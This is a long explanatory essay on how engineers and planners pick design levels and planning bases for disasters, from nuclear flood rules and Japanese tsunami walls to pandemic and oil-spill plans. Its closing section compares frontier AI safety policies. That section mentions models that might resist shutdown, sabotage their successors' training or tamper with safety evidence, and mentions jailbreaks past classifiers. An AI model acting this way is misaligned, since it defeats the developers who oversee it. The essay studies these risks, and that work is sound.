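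Critics point to the two-thirds of plants with higher flood hazards and to the NRC's reliance on past weather data. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ignores climate danger* (2026), a Beyond Nuclear statement republished by nuclear-news, cites a 2024 GAO report that recommended the NRC fully consider the potential effects of climate change. Beyond Nuclear accuses the NRC of looking only at historical data and compares this to driving by the rear-view mirror. The group was a party to the lawsuit, so its account is not neutral, but historical data will understate a growing hazard.

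The NRC has also lost many experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. That weakens the case for plant-by-plant decisions, which require more expert judgement than a general rule.

Both sides can be right because they are mostly talking about different requirements. A regulator can demand too much paperwork for a minor design change and too little flood protection at the same plant. The word "credible" in the July proposal could reduce the paperwork but also weaken the flood protection. In the 1950s, applicants disagreed widely about which accidents were credible. If the NRC now requires solid data before it treats an event as credible, it could exclude warnings like the one TEPCO received in 2002, which rested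 on a short record and which many experts doubted.

The backfit rule requires the NRC to justify adding protection at an existing plant, but it does not require the same justification for removing protection. The NRC could voluntarily estimate how much risk each requirement prevents, and publish the estimate, before relaxing it. The estimate would probably be close to zero for some of the design approvals at Vogtle. To make one for a flood level, the NRC would first need an up-to-date estimate of the flood.

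## What happens when an event exceeds the design level?

When a flood rises higher than a dyke, the damage depends heavily on whether the dyke stays standing. Suppose the sea rises 20 centimetres above a one-kilometre dyke for two hours. The flow over each metre of its length, in cubic metres per second, is roughly

1.7 × *h*^1.5

where *h* is the depth of water above the crest in metres. About 1.1 million cubic metres come over, enough to cover ten square kilometres to a depth of 11 centimetres. Now suppose the same flood tears a gap 100 metres wide in the dyke, and water runs through it four metres deep. In two hours, 9.8 million cubic metres come through the gap alone, and the land lies under about a metre of water. The sea also keeps pouring in after it has dropped below the crest.

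### Why sea walls break

The tsunami of March 2011 destroyed or badly damaged 190 of the about 300 kilometres of dykes on the coast of north-eastern Japan, according to *Structural Measures against Tsunamis*, a World Bank note by Ishiwatari and Sagara. In many places the water was twice as high as the dyke.

*Implications of the 2011 Great East Japan Tsunami on sea defence design* (Raby, Macabuag and colleagues, 2015) reports that many dykes failed from the landward side. Water that comes over a dyke rushes down that side and digs out the ground at its foot, a process engineers call scour. The concrete facing cracks or loses blocks, and the water can then wash out the sand inside.

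The town of Taro had a sea wall that rose 10.65 metres above sea level. The tsunami came over it and destroyed long stretches, although the oldest sections, finished in 1958, survived. In the village of Fudai, the tsunami was about 20 metres high and came over a 15.5-metre floodgate, but the gate held and the water never reached the village centre. Such a high gate was practical in Fudai because the valley is narrow and lies between cliffs.

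Better evidence comes from dykes reinforced against scour. Ishiwatari and Sagara report that 87% of them were undamaged even though the tsunami spilled over them. The water may have been shallower there than at the dykes that broke. Japanese guidance now recommends a foundation up to five metres wide and two metres deep at the landward foot, and interlocking blocks that the water cannot peel off one by one.

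A structure that breaks can still be useful if it breaks slowly. The breakwater at Kamaishi failed, but it cut the tsunami's height by about 40% and delayed it by six minutes, which gave people more time to reach high ground.

### Where the cliff edges are

A dyke that breaks soon after water comes over it has a cliff-edge effect, because a few extra centimetres of water turn minor flooding into a disaster. Some loads are much more likely than others to cause this effect. The IAEA's *Design Considerations for Nuclear Power Plants Against Tsunamis* (2025) explains that current codes require sea walls to be ductile, meaning that they bend before they break, so they have a good deal of reserve strength against water pressure above the design level. Overtopping, scour and weakened soil can still make a wall collapse suddenly, so engineers have to check for them separately.

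Exceeding the design level often does less damage in an earthquake than in a flood. Claims Journal (2012) reports that a 2011 earthquake shook the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia about twice as hard as its designers had planned for, yet the plant had no major damage and later resumed operation. Steel and concrete usually have strength to spare, but an electrical switchboard has no similar margin against water. It works normally while the flood is a centimetre below it and may fail when the water rises a few centimetres higher.

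Two plants can have equally rare design events but very different risks. To compare them, an engineer needs to know what each plant would lose at 10%, 50% and 100% above its design level.

### Layers that fail together

Defence in depth works best when the layers of protection fail independently. For a nuclear plant on a tsunami coast, the IAEA suggests at least two independent permanent barriers, such as a sea wall and watertight buildings. Another emergency power supply on high ground would add a layer. Engineers should also assume that the barriers fail one after another and work out what would still keep the reactor cool.

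As with the two backup generators considered earlier, two layers that each fail 1 time in 100 fail together only 1 time in 10,000 if they are independent. But suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that strikes both. If *p* is the chance that one layer fails and *β* the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is

*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

With *p* at 0.01 and *β* at 0.1, this is 0.00108, or about 1 in 1,000. The second layer reduces the risk by a factor of about ten instead of 100, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk.

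A third layer exposed to the same cause, such as a third generator in a basement that floods, would hardly help. Separating the two existing layers works better. If only 1 in 100 failures strikes both, the chance of losing both falls to about 1 in 5,000. An owner with one spare generator may therefore gain more by moving it uphill than by buying another.

A tsunami makes this separation difficult because an earthquake often comes first. The shaking can cut off a plant's outside power and make the ground under the sea wall sink, which lowers the wall just before the water arrives.

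People's trust in one layer of protection, such as a sea wall, can also weaken another, such as evacuation. *After the Deluge* describes a woman named Otsuka, whose mother and two of her brother's children died in 2011. She says they could have saved themselves by climbing ten metres up the hill behind their house, but they stayed because they thought the village sea wall would protect them.

### Japan's two levels of tsunami

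After the disaster, a Japanese government committee concluded that the country had relied too much on walls. The Central Disaster Management Council's *Report of the Committee for Technical Investigation on Countermeasures for Earthquakes* (2011) introduced a rule that distinguishes two levels of tsunami, now called Level 1 and Level 2.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical return period | About 100 years | About 1,000 years |
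| Range given by Raby and colleagues | 50–60 to 150–160 years | A few hundred to a few thousand years |
| Aim | Keep the water out | Save lives and limit the damage |
| Main means | Sea walls, dykes and breakwaters | Evacuation, land-use planning, and structures that resist collapse |

The committee cited cost and the effect on the coast and the people who use it as reasons for not building walls to Level 2. Ishiwatari and Sagara estimate that such walls would need to be 20 to 30 metres high in places. Towns are instead supposed to keep housing off the most exposed land and provide high ground or strong buildings that people can reach on foot, within about five minutes where tsunamis arrive quickly. Hospitals and government offices should keep working whatever happens.

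The committee also told planners to assume the largest possible tsunami "without hesitation", even where building for it would be impractical. Earlier planners had left out the earthquakes of 869 and 1611 because they could not reproduce them in a model. Under the new rule, officials can decide that a wall is too expensive while still acknowledging that the tsunami could happen. The American commissioners who revised the design basis threat for reactors never distinguished so clearly between what could happen and what to protect against.

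Level 1 is still a modest standard. A wall built for the 100-year tsunami has about a 39% chance of being hit by a larger one within 50 years, the same chance as under the 1% standard in New Orleans. People behind the wall need to be ready to evacuate for tsunamis much smaller than the one in 2011.

Many of them still found the walls too high. In Kesennuma, a city that lost more than 1,200 people, most of the old walls had been two to four metres high, and the new plan included walls of up to 14.7 metres. According to *Tsunami-Stricken Town Resists "Great Wall" Mentality*, an article by a local politician, 75% of the area flooded in 2011 would still have been in the hazard zone after the walls were finished. Some residents wanted higher walls, but most asked why they should lose the shore and the view for a wall that could not stop another tsunami like the last one. Some said the town would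 "feel like a prison".

The wall at Koizumi Beach attracted the most criticism. It is about 100 metres wide, according to *Issues surrounding the seawall construction plans proposed by the Japanese government* (2014), and the cost of the wall and the adjoining river dyke rose from 22.3 billion yen to 49.4 billion. The people who had lived behind it had already moved to higher ground. A fixed return period takes no account of that. Van Dantzig's formula does, and it would recommend a lower wall once there was less to lose. (A large greenhouse has since opened on the vacated land, so there is now more to protect again.)

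Other districts negotiated changes to their planned walls. At Kesennuma's inner harbour, new simulations allowed planners to cut the wall from 6.2 metres to 5.1, and the top metre consists of flaps that lie flat until rising water pushes them up. The city also dropped plans for a 1.3-billion-yen wall that would have protected an abandoned field and a disused railway line. These changes took up to seven years, and towns that argued less may have rebuilt faster.

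Japan had built about 395 kilometres of walls across the region by 2018 at a cost of 1.35 trillion yen, according to a Reuters story carried by EMTV. That is about 3.4 billion yen per kilometre. El Universal reports that some residents complained the walls had taken money from other rebuilding, such as housing. An expert quoted in the same story defends the walls, saying that even one that is too low delays the flood and gives people more time to escape.

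### Portable pumps and generators

American reactor owners responded to Fukushima mainly by preparing for the loss of existing equipment. In March 2012, the NRC required every plant to be able to cool the reactor core and spent fuel, and protect the containment building around the reactor, indefinitely without its permanently installed alternating-current power.

The industry's programme, called FLEX, has three phases, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Operators first use equipment installed in the plant, then connect portable equipment kept on the site, and finally bring in supplies from elsewhere. The first order was for 300 items, including pumps, air compressors and generators.

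Keeping portable generators and shared off-site supplies costs less than redesigning a plant for a larger flood or earthquake. Workers can store a generator in a shed without cutting into a reactor building, and several plants can share the off-site supplies. The same generator is useful whether a flood, an earthquake or something nobody thought of has cut the power, so owners can buy it without first determining how high the water might rise.

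The rules for the equipment are also lighter. Equipment that serves only this purpose falls outside the NRC's general rule on monitoring maintenance, although owners must still keep it in working order. Owners can change their arrangements without asking the NRC first, as long as they can show the new ones comply.

FLEX depends on the equipment surviving and on people reaching and connecting it in time. Suppose a plant's batteries last eight hours and a crew needs five hours to clear a path, move a generator and connect it. The cliff edge is then a three-hour delay, beyond which the operators could lose power for their instruments.

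Where the equipment is kept matters for the same reason. An off-site depot with good transport links may be exposed to tornadoes or earthquakes. The commissioners' 2019 vote allows owners to store equipment on site in places protected only against the old flood estimate. A flood above that level could disable both the installed generators and their replacements.

A defence can work badly when people have to reach it during a disaster, as happened with Japan's floodgates in 2011. Some operators got stuck in traffic on the way to close the gates, and others found that the power or the equipment had failed. Volunteer firefighters and other workers died trying to close the gates. The government later recommended automating the gates or operating them remotely, and removing those that nobody needed.

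Practice would reveal some of these problems in advance. The NRC's guidance calls for FLEX drills every eight years, so an employee who leaves after seven may never have taken part in one. One commenter asked for an exercise at least every three years, and another wanted drills every year or two. The NRC kept the eight-year interval, which matches its existing schedule for emergency exercises. It also argued that a binding drill requirement, which the commissioners dropped in 2019, might discourage better kinds of training.

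### Does a good plan justify a lower wall?

After Fukushima, the NRC's task force called mitigation "an essential element of adequate protection", as quoted in a post on the Center for Progressive Reform's blog. If a mitigation plan actually limits the damage from events above the design level, each extra metre of wall prevents less harm, so it makes sense to build a lower wall.

Suppose the people living behind the hypothetical dyke limit the loss from a flood to €1 billion instead of €10 billion, perhaps by making the dyke resist scour and keeping pumps ready. The best height under Van Dantzig's formula then falls from 2.19 metres to 1.19. The table gives the cost of construction and future floods in millions of euros, excluding the cost of these measures.

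| Metres added | Total cost if the plan works | Total cost if the plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 81 | 276 |
| 2.19 | 112 | 131 |

The lower dyke saves €31 million if the plan works and costs an extra €145 million if the plan fails. It is the better choice only if the plan is more than about 80% likely to work.

Evacuation protects people but not their houses. In Kind's Dutch figures, deaths, injuries and the distress of evacuation made up about 30% of flood damage on average. Even a plan that prevented all of these losses would lower the best height of the invented dyke by only about 15 centimetres. Evacuation is a much better substitute for height on the Japanese coast, where a tsunami can kill a large share of a town and the alternative is a wall 20 metres high.

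The objection to relying on an emergency plan is that it can become an excuse for building a low flood wall. The height of a wall is easy to see, but a weak plan is hard to tell from a strong one until a flood comes. The owner also has a strong incentive to assume the plan will work, because the owner saves construction money immediately, while the people who have to evacuate bear most of the loss if the plan fails.

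A regulator could insist on evidence that an emergency plan works before letting an owner count it towards the required protection. The owner might have to run an unannounced drill at night, with the main road closed and part of the crew missing. If the crew could not start the pumps before the batteries would have run out, the regulator should not accept the plan as a reason for a lower wall.

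## Why do emergency plans stop short of the worst case?

Emergency planners must decide how large a disaster to prepare for before they can work out how many buses, hospital beds or skimming boats they need. The scenario or range of scenarios they choose is called the planning basis. Like the design level of a wall, it usually falls short of the foreseeable worst case. But if a disaster is bigger than planned, officials can still lengthen shifts and borrow equipment from their neighbours, so many planners treat the planning basis as a starting point they can expand.

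Emergency planners have limited money and staff. A county that trains its bus drivers for a nuclear evacuation has less time to train them for the floods it gets every few years.

Expanding a plan works only if the response can grow as fast as the disaster. Suppose a health service can trace the contacts of 2,000 new patients a day. If an epidemic now produces 100 new patients a day and that number doubles every three days, the tracers will reach their limit in about 13 days. Having ten times as many tracers would delay that by only about ten days.

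Planners may also worry that people will stop listening to them if they prepare for a disaster that doesn't happen. In July 2009, early in the swine flu pandemic, the British government published a worst-case figure of 65,000 deaths. By the following March, 457 people had died, and the preparations and response had cost about £1.2 billion. The 65,000 was not a forecast, and preparing for a severe pandemic can be right even if it turns out to be mild. But officials who have had to explain this may choose a lower worst-case figure next time.

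### Ten miles around a reactor

In the 1970s, American state officials asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) how severe an accident the authorities around a nuclear plant should plan for. The NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency set up a task force, which published its answer in December 1978 in the report NUREG-0396.

The task force did not choose a single accident, because a slow leak and a sudden large release call for different measures. It looked at a spectrum of accidents, including meltdowns, in which radioactive material might escape anywhere from half an hour to a day after the trouble began. It then asked how far away people might receive a dose high enough for officials to consider moving or sheltering them. The Environmental Protection Agency's guide level for this was 1 to 5 rem. (One rem is roughly what a person receives from natural sources in three years.)

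The result was an emergency planning zone with a radius of about ten miles, in which officials plan in detail how to warn, shelter and evacuate people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives four main reasons for that distance:

- Accidents within the plant's design basis would not produce doses above the guide level outside the zone.
- Most meltdowns would not do so either.
- Even the worst meltdowns would generally not cause immediately life-threatening doses outside it.
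- Detailed plans for ten miles would give officials a substantial base for a wider response.

The task force knew that some accidents would require action beyond ten miles, but left that action to improvisation. It used estimates that a meltdown had a chance of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and that about 30% of meltdowns would produce doses above the guide level at ten miles. Those estimates imply that such doses at that distance would occur about once in 67,000 years per reactor, or about once in 670 years across 100 reactors. The task force also proposed a second zone, with a radius of about 50 miles, where officials plan to keep contaminated milk and crops out of the food supply but not to evacuate everyone.

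Planning a full evacuation out to 50 miles instead of ten would be a much larger job, because the area grows with the square of the radius. If 500 people live on each square mile, a ten-mile circle contains about 157,000 people and a 50-mile circle about 3.9 million. Most of the extra effort would go toward protecting people whom most accidents would not endanger.

Two disasters have since forced governments to evacuate people living more than ten miles away. After Chernobyl in 1986, the Soviet authorities evacuated about 135,000 people from within 18 miles of the plant, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Size of the Emergency Planning Zones*. In March 2011, the Japanese government widened its evacuation order around Fukushima Daiichi from 3 kilometres to 10 and then to 20 in less than a day. That shows an evacuation can expand quickly. But radioactive material had also fallen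 on the village of Iitate, about 40 kilometres to the north-west, and the government did not tell its residents to leave until April.

The American campaign group NIRS pointed out that the United States had advised its citizens to leave the area within 50 miles of Fukushima, but required detailed evacuation plans only within ten miles of its own plants. In the *EPZ petition for rulemaking* (2012) from the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League (BREDL), several environmental and civic groups argued that the accident studies used to justify the zone underestimated the risks and that many more people now lived near some plants. The NRC rejected a petition for larger zones in 2014, partly because officials can evacuate people beyond ten miles if necessary.

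That answer is reasonable if the plan for the inner zone still works when people outside it start moving too. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, but about 144,000 people left. If that happens near a large city, people from outside the zone may fill the roads that those closest to the reactor need.

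### Smaller zones for smaller reactors

Small reactors contain less radioactive material, so the same reasoning can lead to a smaller zone. As a rough illustration, suppose that the dose is proportional to the amount released and falls with the distance to the power of 1.5. If a large reactor needs a ten-mile zone, one that would release a twentieth as much needs

10 / 20^(2/3) ≈ 1.4 miles

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) allows the owners of such reactors to calculate their own emergency planning zone instead of using the standard ten miles. The rule does not cover existing large reactors. The zone must include the area where a person could receive a radiation dose of more than 1 rem over four days in a "credible" accident, and where people would need prompt protection that officials have arranged in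 advance. If the zone ends at the site fence, the owner does not need a dedicated evacuation plan for the neighbours.

A proposed rule for microreactors would go further by limiting a faster licensing route to applicants who show, among other things, that the dose from an accident would stay within 1 rem at the site boundary, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. In its July 2026 licensing overhaul, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also proposed making flexible zones available to every type of reactor, as its *NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing in Decades* (2026) explains.

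Planning a ten-mile evacuation would be wasteful for a reactor that could never require one, but the owner calculates the zone from the same safety analysis that describes the reactor's accidents. If that analysis underestimates the release by a factor of ten, the small reactor in the example needs a zone of 6.3 miles, not 1.4. The ten-mile zone doesn't depend on the analysis of any particular plant, so it can still help protect people when that analysis is wrong. A zone that ends at the fence also gives local officials a much smaller base for expanding their response, and providing that base was one of the original reasons for accepting ten miles.

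Other changes could make such a mistake more harmful. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes keeping the preference for thinly populated sites but allowing reactors in more crowded areas if a comparison of the risks and benefits to society justifies it. A local authority could reasonably ask for a basic evacuation plan there even if the calculated zone is tiny, since a basic plan costs far less than one with sirens and regular full-scale exercises.

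### Britain's reasonable worst case

British planners work from reasonable worst-case scenarios. For each risk, a government department describes the worst version it finds plausible, leaving out variants it considers highly unlikely, and then estimates how likely that version is and what it would do. The full assessment is secret, but the government publishes a shorter version called the National Risk Register. In 2017 the register had separate scenarios for pandemic influenza and for a new infectious disease:

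| | Pandemic influenza | New infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms | Up to half the population | Several thousand |
| Deaths | 20,000 to 750,000 | Up to 100 |

The upper figure for influenza, 750,000 deaths, assumes that half of 60 million people fall ill and 2.5% of those die. The government's 2011 influenza strategy asked local planners to aim to cope with less than half that number, 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths over as little as 15 weeks.

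Covid-19 then killed more than 225,000 people in the United Kingdom. That was well within the planners' range for influenza, but over 2,000 times their figure for a new disease.

They had based the smaller scenario largely on SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that spread mainly from people who were already visibly ill, so health workers could find and isolate them. For influenza, the government assumed it could not stop the virus from spreading and would have to treat the sick, mostly with antiviral drugs, and later vaccinate. Neither scenario covered a new virus that spread as widely as influenza, had no drug or vaccine, and might still be worth trying to contain.

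Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Her *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) called the 2011 strategy outdated and found that the government had virtually abandoned it on first encountering Covid-19. Ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and had not sufficiently challenged the advice they got. City A.M.'s *Covid-19 Inquiry* reports her finding that nobody had held exercises for mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns, and that the governments "could and should" have assessed the risk of a new pathogen causing a pandemic.

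That last finding is fair even without hindsight. Influenza had caused four pandemics since 1918, so it was sensible to make it the main scenario. But SARS had shown in 2003 that a new coronavirus could kill about one in ten of the people it infected. Planners didn't need to predict Covid-19 to ask what would happen if the next one spread more easily. That would have been a foreseeable variation on a past event, like moving a recorded storm to a neighbouring valley.

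Besides criticising the choice of disease, Hallett found that planners relied too much on a single scenario and concentrated on coping with a disease instead of preventing its spread, according to NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry Module 1 report* (2024), a briefing from the association of English health service trusts. She also found that they gave too little thought to how one risk sets off another and to long-term effects on vulnerable people, and that they did not link the risk assessment closely enough to the plans.

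The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* therefore calls for a wider range of scenarios instead of single worst cases. Planning for ten scenarios takes more work than planning for one, and the same few officials may have to do it. Planners can save effort by looking for tasks that many of the scenarios share. For example, a system that can quickly expand testing is useful against almost any new infection, unlike a stockpile of influenza drugs.

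The government had begun to change its approach before Hallett reported. In the 2023 risk register, it replaced the influenza scenario with one for a pandemic of any respiratory disease, with up to 840,000 deaths. The governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had sent her their responses to the report by January 2025, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*. In autumn 2025 the British government ran a national pandemic exercise called Pegasus. (Hallett had asked for the country's pandemic strategy to be tested at least every three years.)

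A broader scenario is an improvement, but planners can still become too attached to its numbers, and a disease that spreads by touch or mainly kills children would require different preparations. Exercises also do not fix the weaknesses they reveal. In 2016 an influenza exercise called Cygnus showed that Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic. By June 2020, several months after Covid-19 arrived, officials had fully acted on only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons.

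### The oil spill that was in the plan

Planners in Alaska had considered a spill close in kind and size to the one that occurred. Alyeska, the consortium of oil companies that ran the tanker terminal at Valdez, considered a spill of 1,000 to 2,000 barrels the most likely in Prince William Sound. The state had insisted that Alyeska's 1987 plan also cover a spill of 200,000 barrels, which Alyeska thought was highly unlikely and would happen about once in 241 years.

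In March 1989 the Exxon Valdez ran aground in the sound and spilled about 258,000 barrels. That was only 29% more than the larger scenario, so the size of the scenario does not explain why the response went so badly. Alyeska had promised in its plan to have equipment at the scene within about five hours, but the barge meant to carry it was under repair, with the gear unloaded, and took about 14 hours to arrive. Alyeska had also disbanded its full-time spill team in the early 1980s. The weather stayed calm for more than two days, but there were too few boats and skimmers to collect much of the oil before a storm spread it along the coast. *The Fate of the Oil Spilled from the Exxon Valdez* (Wolfe et al., 1994) estimated that crews eventually recovered or disposed of about 14% of the oil.

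The spill could have been worse, since four-fifths of the ship's roughly 1.26 million barrels of oil stayed on board. The following year, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which requires tanker owners to plan for the loss of the entire cargo in bad weather. Owners of offshore oil wells must plan for the "largest foreseeable discharge" in the same conditions. Owners must also secure the necessary people and equipment in advance, by contract or another approved means.

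The law requires owners to be ready to remove the oil only "to the maximum extent practicable". Coast Guard rules also cap the equipment that a tanker owner must have under contract, because the country has a limited number of skimmers. So even a plan that includes the worst case may not provide enough capacity to deal with it.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and left BP's Macondo well pouring oil into the sea for 87 days. The well released about 62,000 barrels a day at its peak. BP's response plan for the Gulf covered up to 250,000 barrels a day, four times as much, which was large enough to meet the standard of the 1990 law.

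BP had also written that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day. The government later estimated that the well had released 4.9 million barrels and that skimmers had collected about 3% of the oil. That is roughly 1,700 barrels a day, or about one three-hundredth of the stated capacity.

Part of the difference comes from how regulators rated skimmers. They multiplied the amount a machine could pump in an hour by 24 hours and then by 20%, to allow for darkness, waves and other delays. A skimmer that pumps 500 barrels an hour therefore counted as

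500 × 24 × 0.2 = 2,400 barrels a day

A skimmer can collect only the oil it reaches. If it sweeps a path 20 metres wide at half a metre per second, through oil a tenth of a millimetre thick, it reaches about 23 barrels an hour, or 270 in a 12-hour day, however powerful its pump is. Macondo's oil rose through about a mile of water and spread over a huge area, which left much of it thin by the time the boats arrived.

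In *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission that investigated the disaster described other signs that nobody had thought hard about the plan. BP copied material from government websites without checking whether it applied to the Gulf, and so listed walruses and sea otters among the local wildlife. The federal regulator approved the plan with these errors in it.

The main problem was that nobody could quickly close a damaged well a mile under the sea, and more skimmers would not have solved it. Engineers had to design and build much of the equipment while the oil flowed. Although the plan had included the worst case for years, oil companies built devices for capping such wells and kept them ready only after the blowout. Regulators then required deepwater drillers to show that they had access to these devices.

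The law still helped, because it meant BP had contracts with response companies that owned ships and trained crews. The response grew to more than 40,000 people. Alaska's requirement is more specific. Since 1990 the state has required operators of large oil tankers to have enough equipment in or near the region to contain and clean up 300,000 barrels within 72 hours. Tugs now escort loaded tankers out of Prince William Sound, and local fishing crews train to handle booms. No comparable spill has tested these arrangements, but inspectors can at least count the boats and watch the drills.

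### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke (1999) calls such plans "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable*, and Alyeska's plan is one of his main examples. An airline can write a useful plan for an engine failure because pilots have dealt with many engine failures, but nobody has recovered most of the oil from a very large spill on the open sea. An oil company that wants to run tankers still has to assure the government and the public that it could do this. In Clarke's view, the company therefore writes a plan whose main use is to persuade people that the danger is under control.

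Planners make emergency plans plausible by comparing an unfamiliar disaster with something they understand. On Long Island, the electricity company that built the Shoreham nuclear plant treated an evacuation largely as a traffic problem, like an unusually heavy rush hour. But unlike commuters, residents would be fleeing radiation, and parents would first have to collect their children from school. The local government decided that no plan could protect its residents and refused to take part. The plant cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial operation.

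In Clarke's account, many planners sincerely believe what they write, which makes it harder for them to notice that an important step has never worked. He worries most that governments will permit dangerous activities because a plan exists. The 1987 plan may have helped tankers keep sailing through Prince William Sound without enough spill-response equipment, just as a sea wall can encourage people to build on land that still floods.

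One way to tell whether a plan is a fantasy before it fails is to find the step on which everything else depends and ask whether anyone has done it at the necessary scale. A plan to skim half a million barrels of oil a day would have failed that test in 2009, because no one had done it. A plan to warn and move the people within ten miles of a rural reactor would probably have passed, because emergency services have often evacuated towns of that size.

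Defenders of planning reply that the work is valuable even when the scenario is wrong. In December 1982, a chemical tank exploded in Taft, Louisiana. Officials used the evacuation plan they had drawn up for the nearby Waterford nuclear plant, which was not yet operating, to move about 17,000 people. They already knew which roads to use and whom to call.

This reply is strongest where different disasters require the same tasks, as at Taft. Britain's influenza planning only partly helped with Covid-19. Hospitals used masks and gloves from the influenza stockpile in the first weeks, but the stockpile contained no gowns. In 2019, advisers had recommended buying them, but the government had not yet done so when the virus arrived.

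## What are AI safeguards designed to withstand?

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, also have to decide which disasters to prepare for. They have no record of past catastrophes, so they imagine ways a model could cause one and ask what abilities it would need. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies based on this approach, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

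### The catastrophes that developers plan for

A model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of this ability. At the "High" level, the model can meaningfully help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. At the "Critical" level, it can enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new weapon, or do all the technical work itself through connected equipment. OpenAI thinks the spread of that ability could cause millions of deaths.

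A model could also carry out severe cyberattacks. OpenAI rates a model High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

Finally, people could lose control of the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, describes this as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) focuses for now on models that AI companies use internally, which might sabotage the training of their successors or tamper with evidence about their own safety. Both companies also watch for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because the other dangers could then arrive before anyone is ready.

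### How a threshold triggers safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says its model needs stronger safeguards. Unlike the owner of a dyke, who has to monitor the sea, an AI developer has to monitor its own product, which can become more dangerous as the developer improves it.

Developers test each new model for the abilities they worry about. OpenAI promises that if it finds a model has reached its High capability level, it will not release the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, and it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

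The safeguards depend on the danger. Against known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses separate AI systems called classifiers to block dangerous requests. It also protects its models from theft and pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the safeguards.

The tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI says in its governance framework that a low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not prove the model has it. Someone with better tools might also draw out abilities the testers missed, so OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. When OpenAI has been unable to rule out that a model crossed a threshold, it has sometimes acted as if the model did cross it, which provides a kind of safety margin.

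Anthropic once quantified this margin. Its tests were meant to provide a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods) to reach the threshold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a figure Anthropic uses as an illustration, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. The company dropped the number in October 2024 because nobody could predict abilities that precisely. That was honest, since the tests could not support the margin, but it left outsiders unable to tell how much warning the company would have.

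In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used for AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

### What the policies leave out

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's framework of April 2025, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which METR quoted in December 2025.

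| Developer | Threats with thresholds | Left out or handled elsewhere | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | No separate threshold for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons; the current security standard excludes sophisticated insiders and those working for a state | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with board and trust approval in some cases |
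| OpenAI | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Persuasion; nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI, which it is still studying | Company leaders, advised by a safety group and overseen by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; misaligned AI | The weapons threshold covers help to attackers with low to medium resources, not to well-resourced ones | Google's internal governance bodies |

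The harms OpenAI tracks most closely must involve thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They must also be harms that people could not have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and they must either strike at once or be impossible to remedy. These criteria exclude harms that build up slowly and that people can still correct, however large they might become.

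Some of the gaps have practical reasons. OpenAI says it can't fully study nuclear weapons without classified information, and that anyone building one would still need material that is very hard to get. It deals with persuasion through other rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning.

More surprisingly, none of the four thresholds in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy is specifically about cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the threats covered by the 2025 version. Anthropic says the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and that it deals with other harms elsewhere. Anthropic may therefore have good defences against misuse by hackers, but no cyber ability triggers stronger ones under this policy.

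Anthropic's current security standard, ASL-3, also excludes some insiders. In May 2025 the company decided that the standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or any insider compromised by a state. It had previously excluded only the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders. Anthropic said that few employees would be able to steal a model. It also argued that the main weapons danger came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. This second argument is weaker if the thief publishes the model, because anyone with enough computing power could then run it without safeguards.

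At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough work for the company that wants to sell it. Anthropic has added some checks. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve any decision to go ahead that it justifies mainly by the risks other developers already create. The trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

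### Who might steal a model?

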